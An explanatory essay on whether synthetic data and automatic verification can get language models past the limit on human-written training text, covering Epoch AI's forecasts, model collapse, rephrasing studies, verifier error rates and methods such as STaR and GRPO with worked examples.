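# Synthetic data and automatic checking as a way past data limits in mathematics and coding, and how far the method generalises

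## The limit on human-written training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. That text is finite, and for several years researchers have tried to work out when developers will run out of it and what they can do then. One option is synthetic data, which is training data that a model or program produces. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check a model's attempt by comparing it with a known result, running tests on it or going through a proof line by line. Developers then train the model on the attempts that pass. How far this method can go is disputed. It is unclear whether it gives models abilities that the human text did not already contain, and fields such as biology rarely offer a check as quick or certain.

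### Pretraining and tokens

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model practises predicting the next token of a text an enormous number of times. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 0.8 English words per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be only 0.11. The average of these penalties is the loss, or log-perplexity, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to lower it.

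A language model can learn to predict the next token from almost any text, because the text itself contains the right answer and nobody has to label it. This teaches the model more than spelling and grammar, since a model that predicts the last line of a worked calculation well has learned something about calculating. The model at the end of this stage, before any further training, is called a base model.

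Larger models need more text to make good use of their size. Pretraining takes roughly C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With C fixed, a developer can train a bigger model or use more text, but not both. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 result Epoch AI uses, found that the two should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as much text and a hundred times as much computing. Datasets have grown accordingly. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on a collection of about 9 billion tokens. The model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) processed 30 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, more than three thousand times as many.

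### Epoch AI's forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of text for training at about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion words, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This effective stock includes only public text by human authors, excludes text too poor to train on, and is adjusted because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

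Two years earlier, the group had estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. It raised the estimate because of two findings from 2023. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is so much larger, this multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. Most of the increase came from a changed view of which text is usable and how often it can be reused. The forecast's wide interval is justified, since two results changed it this much.

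Epoch AI combined two projections of dataset size to estimate when developers would exhaust the stock of human-written text. One extended the historical growth rate, and the other was based on how much text the expected growth in computing would require. Together they gave an 80% chance that developers would start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. At the optimal ratio of text to model size, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, a scale Epoch AI expected developers to reach in 2028.

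Developers have a commercial reason to depart from that ratio. Answering a user's question takes more computing on a larger model, so a small model trained on extra text, a practice called overtraining, is cheaper to run. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of ten, using about 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With total computing held fixed, overtraining by a factor of 100 means a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text. Epoch AI found, using a simple model of revenues and costs, that a profit-maximising developer might go that far. Overtraining by a factor of 5 brought the date of full use forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 brought it to 2025.

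It is hard to tell how accurate the forecast has been, because the leading companies seldom publish the size of their datasets. Patel and Han write that developers now overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times, the case in which the text should have run out first. But training budgets may be smaller than outsiders assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays from the company's statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including later training stages. By the formula above, that budget corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens at the optimal ratio and about 180 trillion at hundredfold overtraining. So a run of this size could need a small fraction of the stock or more than half of it. The formula is also a rough guide for newer "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Microsoft AI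 places the optimum for its own sparse design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, and its main runs use 500 to 1,000.

Progress would not stop suddenly once developers had used all the text. They could keep enlarging models while training on the same dataset, and Epoch AI calculated that this might be equivalent to as much as a further hundredfold increase in computing before the gains levelled off. It thought progress beyond 2030 would need something new, possibly synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning. Epoch AI did not include synthetic data in its estimate. It wrote that such data had so far reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains like mathematics and coding.

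### Text, problems and records of work

The 300 trillion figure is for text in general. People who talk about a "data wall" often fail to distinguish a shortage of such text from a shortage of hard problems or of records of how experts work. More web pages would not fix either of the last two.

Hard problems with known answers are scarce even where text is plentiful. A model that learns from its own attempts needs problems to attempt and a way to tell whether it succeeded. The web holds a vast number of school exercises, but a strong model already gets nearly all of them right, so it learns little from them. Problems at the edge of its ability come from competitions, examinations and research, and people write those slowly. Developers can ease this shortage by generating new problems together with their answers, or by using a check that needs no stored answer, such as a proof checker.

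Records of expert work are missing either because experts seldom write them or because they keep them private. A journal article reports an experiment that worked and omits most of the ones that did not. A finished program rarely comes with an account of how its author debugged it. Companies and laboratories hold some of these records, but Epoch AI left private data out of its estimate, citing legal obstacles and the fact that the data is scattered among competing owners.

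Developers can pay experts to produce such records or try to do without them. After pretraining, Microsoft AI's model began reinforcement learning (RL) without any written-out traces of reasoning to imitate. In RL, a model makes attempts and training shifts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. In mathematics, a model can apparently work out for itself much of what an expert's notes would have shown it. But this evidence is limited, because the pretraining text included books and academic papers, which must contain many worked solutions, and because a mathematics competition is about as easy to mark as any test of reasoning.

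### Pretraining in 2026

If a shortage of text were already holding pretraining back, base models should have stopped getting better at prediction. Outsiders could only guess whether they had until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of these figures for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In terms of Raschka's example, a year at the old rate raised the typical probability of the right token by about 2%, and a year at the new rate would raise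 it by about 17%.

The curve was nearly flat for a long stretch before the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that perplexity began to fall substantially only with GPT-5.3. The post also relays doubts about the measurement: the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, the code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. Because the sample is all code, the curve is also weak evidence about prediction of other kinds of text. Still, an artifact would have to be large to produce a sevenfold change in slope, and the simplest interpretation is that pretraining has not hit a limit.

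The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the loss fell because OpenAI, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a good deal of unused computing power all at once. On this account, the flat stretch had little to do with a lack of text, and the steep fall after it was partly catching up.

Better selection of existing text is another possible cause. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of each year's published training recipe and each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in the data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in the models. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they warn that careful selection probably matters less for big models, which have spare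 capacity for mediocre text. If the result does hold for big models, data has driven much of the progress, but a fixed stock of text limits how much further selection can help.

Synthetic data may also have contributed, but none of the loss curves is evidence that it did, because each curve shows only one number per model, whatever text the model was trained on. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a predictor on "a very large corpus of data", without dividing the corpus by origin, and the change of slope that Cotra and Denain calculate would be the same for any mixture. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the big laboratories use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse. Microsoft AI chose not to use text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove it from the web pages it collected. Its model performed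 about as well as others of its size, so a developer can evidently still build a strong base model from human text alone.

The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point in December 2026 when he published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures with which he supported it, which set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability:

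| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at prediction but only third in capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with this explanation. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when the laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

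Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the share of progress that pretraining does not explain, using open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether the large companies' closed models follow the same pattern. Conversely, OpenAI's loss improved sharply in 2026 without a corresponding improvement in two broad capability indexes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens.

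### The argument in five premises

Much recent progress has come from a stage of training that relies far more on models' own attempts than on new human text. The argument that this kind of training offers a way past the data limit has five premises.

1. Human-written data is finite, and developers will exhaust the useful part of it.
2. A model's own attempts, together with a verifier, add information that the model did not have before. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether an attempt is correct.
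3. Mathematics and programming have cheap verifiers.
4. The resulting gains go beyond what the human data already held.
5. The method reaches other fields, either because people find verifiers for them or through transfer, which is improvement on kinds of task that the training did not include.

Hardly anyone disputes that the supply of human-written training text is finite, but it is very uncertain when it will run out. The second premise is less obvious than it looks, because a model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked output can get worse, an effect known as model collapse. The verifier therefore has to supply something that the model's attempts lack. Of the five premises, the easiest to observe is that work in mathematics and programming can be checked with little effort, although such checks can be faulty.

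Most of the disagreement concerns the last two premises. A skeptic about the fourth can accept that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the main form of the method, makes models far more reliable, but still hold that it only teaches them to find answers they could already reach more often. In that case, human data would still limit what models can do, and checking would help them get closer to that limit. Under the fifth premise, a field can benefit either from automatic checks of its own claims or from what models learn in mathematics and code. Biology could therefore benefit even if nobody ever builds a fast and trustworthy check for biological claims, provided that what models learn from proofs and programs helps them reason about cells.

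## When data made by a model adds something new

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use "synthetic" for anything an automated process supplies for training, including scores and a verifier's feedback. If people write a mathematics problem and a model writes a solution that passes a check, only the solution is synthetic. Whether such data can teach a model anything new depends mostly on how it was produced.

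### Four kinds of synthetic data

In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The system described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) turned a sentence about where and when the Delphi method arose into a question and a short answer. A faithful rephrasing can make a document's facts easier to learn, but it adds no new ones. If the model departs from the document, it may add facts or errors that it picked up in its own training.

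Distillation means training one model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The answers add something new when they contain facts or skills the student lacks. Distillation is an efficient way to spread abilities from large models to small ones, but it can't be used on the strongest model, which has no teacher.

A program can also generate problems together with their answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) filled five-by-five matrices with random numbers and had a computer calculate their eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space. A program can produce unlimited examples this way, and the new information comes from its rules and the computation used to run it. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, learned from program-generated problems. However, someone must first write the program, which is possible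 only where a definite procedure can find the answer or build a problem around it.

The last kind of synthetic data consists of a model's own attempts that a verifier has accepted. The model wrote all of this text, so the only new information is the verifier's judgement of which attempts were right.

These kinds overlap in practice. When a large model rephrases text to train a small one, the result is partly distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the original text.

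### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about synthetic data in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, and called the resulting decline model collapse.

The simplest argument from Shumailov and colleagues assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly. A developer samples M sentences from it and trains the next model on them. A sentence with a probability of 1/M has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Rare sentences drop out one after another, and if the process continues long enough, only one sentence remains. Something similar happens when each generation fits a bell curve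 to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve. The spread shrinks to zero while the curve drifts away from the original data. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early collapse" and the convergence on something narrow and unlike the original data "late collapse". Real models add two further errors, because they may be too limited to represent the data and because training may not find the best fit.

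The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. (A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.) For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then predicted the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size for the next generation. With no real text after the first round, perplexity in later generations worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

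This experiment was a severe test. It generated text with beam search, which favours probable text and so probably narrowed the data faster than ordinary sampling would. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that collapse takes many generations for simple distributions and large samples. Most importantly, the worst results came from discarding all the real text after one round, which a developer has no reason to do.

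### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared training on synthetic data in place of the old data with training on both. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, sampled a new dataset of the same size from each model, and used it to train a fresh model. Models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on an equally large dataset of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the growing dataset alone does not explain the difference.

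They also proved a version of this result for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round i adds only about 1/i² as much error as the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays below a fixed limit. For a purely synthetic dataset that grows every round, the terms are 1/i instead, and their sum rises slowly but without limit.

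Accumulating data did not fully protect every kind of model. With an image generator trained on faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. In the language experiment, a fixed original dataset to return to prevented collapse, even though this "real" data, TinyStories, was itself written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Later work has mostly confirmed that accumulation prevents complete collapse, according to the literature review in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026). The paper studies a subtler failure, in which a model still works in general but no longer covers some rare kind of data properly. A developer could easily miss this because average scores would hardly change.

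### Synthetic text in pretraining

Keeping the real data in the training mix stops a model from getting worse, but developers who are short of text want synthetic data to improve it. Most studies of synthetic text in pretraining use rephrased text and train for only one round, which is a much milder test than training a series of models, each on the previous one's output.

In the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large training budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%, and training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training only on "textbooks"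 that a model wrote from keywords and outlines, without a source document, gave notably worse results, and Kang and colleagues saw some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that a much higher share of synthetic data worked best. They varied the share from 10% to 90%, and benchmark scores peaked at about 16.8 between 60% and 80%, compared with 13.8 for good web text. Much of the gap between the two studies may come from what they measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicted human-written text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions. Niklaus and colleagues' rephrasings were also often in question-and-answer form, and they warn that some of the gain may reflect this similarity. Their synthetic text also slightly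 lowered scores on two tests of common sense, but mixing in web text recovered most of the loss.

Both studies found that a bigger rewriting model was not reliably better. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, rewriters with 12 or 27 billion parameters had little or no advantage over one with 1 billion. Variety in the rewritten text mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. SmolLM2's text trained better models than Qwen 3's, even though only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, while Qwen 3 followed its instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began exactly the same way.

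Rephrasing can also recover text that developers would otherwise discard. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that the strict filters behind recent datasets remove about 90% of web text, a problem they address partly by rephrasing. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rephrased low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. If the effect holds for large models, more text is usable than strict filters keep.

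Two further studies measured how far rephrasing can stretch a fixed amount of text:

| Study | Model size | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million parameters | 32 rephrasings of each document | equivalent to 1.48 times as much real text |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million parameters | explanations inserted into each document | equivalent to 1.80 times as much real text |
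| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion parameters | rephrasing and reformatting, adapted to the model | 3.4 to 5.2 times the effective text that repetition gives |

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of simple rephrasing levelled off at around 32 versions per document. Their rewriter had 8 billion parameters and had been trained on far more text than the model it helped, so some of the benefit probably came from distillation, although they argue that distillation does not explain all of it. Yu and Xiong tried harder to exclude outside knowledge by rewarding their rewriter for staying faithful to the source, but it was still a pretrained model, and they used a separate collection of text to help decide which rephrasings would be useful.

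These gains are useful but limited. At the optimal ratio of text to model size, five times as much effective text would support about 25 times as much computing. That would postpone a shortage by some years at most, and nobody has publicly shown that the multiplier holds for the largest models. Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that larger models tolerate a smaller share of synthetic text.

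Companies still use such text on a large scale. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a 20-trillion-token dataset for Arcee AI's Trinity models, about half of it synthetic. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports average scores 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points above those of a leading rephrased dataset, for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, DatologyAI sells this kind of data and ran the comparison itself.

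A few researchers have dropped web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset that models wrote from chosen source documents. Small models trained on it made fewer factual errors than others of their size, despite training on 10 to 140 times less text. Their knowledge was also narrower. When asked about things outside the source documents, one model declined to answer for 67% of subjects, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the high rate shows that the model's facts came from those documents. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, SYNTH scored 10.03 against 13.77 for the best web dataset, so its value seems to depend heavily on what one measures.

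Training a model on non-language data generated by a program, such as nested brackets that have to match or patterns that simple rules produce on a grid, has had mixed results as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that such a warm-up saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of pretraining, apparently because it taught the model to retrieve information from far back in a text. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit shrank as the amount of natural text grew, and that when text was scarcest, repeating it beat every synthetic warm-up. A model can evidently learn a useful skill without any human text, but so far the effect on general language ability looks modest.

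### The objection that a model cannot teach itself

In all these cases, the new information came from outside the model being trained, whether from a document, a larger model or a program. A model that learns from its own attempts seems to have no such source. It can only write what it is already able to write, so it is unclear how training on that output could teach it anything.

Information theory supports this objection. Let X be the truth about some task and Z the state of the model, and let I(X; Z) be the mutual information between them, which measures how much the model's state reveals about the truth. If model Z₁ generates data and model Z₂ trains on that data alone, the data processing inequality gives

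I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁).

A model trained only on another model's output can contain at most as much information about the subject as the first model. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar theorem for statistics, in terms of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can be used to estimate an unknown quantity. For example, a clinic that measures 100 patients and generates 10,000 artificial ones from the results learns nothing more about the disease from the artificial patients.

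Li and colleagues accept the inequality but point out that it applies only to a closed loop. If an outside signal S, such as a verifier's verdicts, helps decide what the model trains on, the limit becomes

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁).

The extra term is the information in the verdicts that the model did not already contain. Random sampling gives the verifier a variety of attempts to choose from, but adds no information by itself. The formula gives only an upper limit, so improvement is possible but not guaranteed. The verdicts also have to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that worked out its own grading criteria and trained on its earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed.

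I think this reply is right for facts about the world, but it does not quite work for mathematics.

 

A proof checker's verdict follows from axioms and rules of logic that are probably already in the model's training data. A reasoner with unlimited time could derive the verdict from them, so the verdict would add no information and the extra term would be zero.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) answer this version of the objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who can already derive everything that follows from a set of rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone, by playing against itself, yet on the standard account it learned almost nothing. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power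 can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it. A model that has read the axioms is in much the same position as a beginner who has read the rules of chess. However, epiplexity does not show whether the extracted structure will be useful for a particular task. Nor does more computation help the clinic with 100 patients, because it cannot replace the missing measurements.

In an eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues, a model often produced a right answer but did not rank it first. They trained the model on 200,000 examples, and its first answer was right, to within 1%, in 20.2% of cases. When it kept 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the one it rated most probable was right in only 19.2%. They then trained new models on the first model's answers. Without filtering, even a model trained on 10 million answers was worse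 than the original. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

### False passes and false fails

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong attempt (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). The damage from false passes depends on how often the model is right to begin with.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 20% of them are right. The verifier accepts all 200 right attempts and 5% of the 800 wrong ones, which is 40, so 83% of the 240 accepted attempts are right. If the problems are harder and only 1% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts the 10 right attempts and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted attempts are right. The share falls because there are now 99 wrong attempts for every right one, up from four, and the verifier still accepts 5% of them.

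The table gives the share of kept data that is right for several combinations, assuming no false fails:

| Attempts that are right | 5% of wrong attempts pass | 0.2% pass | 0.01% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 83% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 33% | 91% |

To get back to 83% on the harder problems, the developer needs a verifier that passes only about 0.2% of wrong attempts, 25 times fewer. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers. This makes it difficult to push a model beyond what it can already do, because it usually gets problems at the edge of its ability wrong.

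False fails, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, do less harm when attempts take little compute, because the developer can generate more. They matter more when correct attempts are rare, or when the verifier consistently rejects one kind of correct answer, such as a solution in an unusual form. In the second case, the model never trains on that kind of answer, and the range of its answers may narrow as in model collapse.

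Feng and colleagues calculated the breakdown point, the error rate in the generated answers above which filtering fails altogether. If the verifier accepts a fraction φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 1/(1 + ψ/φ), where half of the kept data is right. In their idealised case, with two possible answers to each question and unlimited data, a model trained on the kept data is always right below this error rate and always wrong above it. For the verifier in the example, the breakdown point is about 95%, which is higher than the error rate on the easier problems but lower than the error rate on the harder ones.

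Real tasks can often tolerate more verifier errors. In the eigenvalue experiment, new models began to beat the original at a setting where the verifier accepted about 54% of wrong answers, so only about a third of the kept data was right. This is probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas when a question has only two possible answers, all wrong answers to it are the same. A verifier that keeps accepting the same mistake is therefore more harmful than one that errs at random. In the analysis in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a larger synthetic dataset reduces the error from limited sampling but does not remove the error from the verifier.

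A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues also had Llama 2 write news summaries and used Llama 3, which writes better ones, to choose among them. This worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own choices worked better, but they also favoured certain news articles, so the model may have gained from the selection of articles as well as from the summaries.

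## How a model learns from its own checked attempts

Training on checked attempts is a loop. A developer picks a problem and has the model attempt it several times. The model chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ and some may succeed. A verifier checks every attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The updated model then attempts the next problem.

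Suppose the task is to divide 7^100 by 5 and give the remainder. In one attempt, the model uses the fact that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat every four steps, and correctly answers 1. In another, it makes a mistake and answers 3. The verifier only compares the final number with the stored answer, so the developer needs problems and answers but no written solutions.

### Fine-tuning on the successful attempts

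The simplest method is to discard the failed attempts and use the rest for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had thousands of questions with answers but only a handful of examples of written-out reasoning. They showed the model these examples and had it reason through each question in the same style. They then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in the right answer and had the new model attempt the questions again. They repeated this process until accuracy stopped rising.

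The model eventually stopped solving new problems, because problems it always got wrong added nothing to the training data. So Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training text. At the start, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning.

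When Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hints in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. They left hints out and sampled many attempts per problem, using Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Fine-tuning on the models' own successful solutions improved them considerably more than fine-tuning on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting, or learning the particular problems too closely. Although the models could supply their own solutions, the number of problems was still limited.

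Researchers often call this loop expert iteration, after a 2017 method. In that method, a slow search finds better moves than the model would choose alone, and the model learns to imitate them. STaR replaces the search with a filter that discards wrong answers.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed that their method approximates reinforcement learning. If an attempt o at a question q earns a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the direction in which to change the model's parameters is the average of

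r × ∇ log π(o | q),

where π(o | q) is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and ∇ log π(o | q) is the change in parameters that would raise this probability fastest. When r is 0 the whole term disappears, so failures have no effect. A problem that the model solves eight times out of eight also contributes eight examples, while a hard problem that it solves once contributes only one, although the model has more to learn from the hard problem.

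### Comparing attempts within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with both weaknesses by scoring each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) The score is called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward for attempt i, "mean" is the group's average reward, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

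Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two passes together weigh as much as the six failures, so the advantages sum to zero. The same calculation gives these values for other results:

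| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect on training, and so does a rare failure on a problem the model usually solves. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Programmers add a tiny constant to the formula's denominator so that it doesn't divide zero by zero in this case.

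The same advantage applies to every token in an attempt, so if a solution contains a pointless detour but ends in the right answer, training reinforces the detour too. The difference between useful and useless steps shows only over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in attempts that pass.

The full method also limits how far the model can move at once. In the version that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used at the Chinese company DeepSeek, training maximises the average over many questions of

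(1/G) × Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL ].

The ratio ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model produced it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

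GRPO is a simplification of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. The prediction is also hard, because a model that reasons at length may later reverse what it wrote early on. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of Guo and colleagues' paper, compared the two methods on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO was left at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it takes less memory and computing and is easier to use.

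### Problems at the right level

A group in which every attempt fails has no effect, so the loop can only start on problems that the model sometimes solves. If the model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a pass with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups have no effect. A group of 64 would contain a pass only about 6% of the time, and the developer would need nearly 700 attempts for an even chance of seeing one. But if the model succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight contain both a pass and a failure.

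Very easy problems are just as wasteful, because at a 99.9% success rate almost every group of attempts consists entirely of passes. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues calculated how fast the success rate on a problem changes under an idealised version of GRPO with a perfect verifier. The speed is proportional to (s(1 − s))^1.5, where s is the success rate, and is highest at 50%. By this formula, learning at a success rate of 10% is about a fifth as fast as at 50%, at 1% it is less than a hundredth as fast, and at exactly zero there is no learning.

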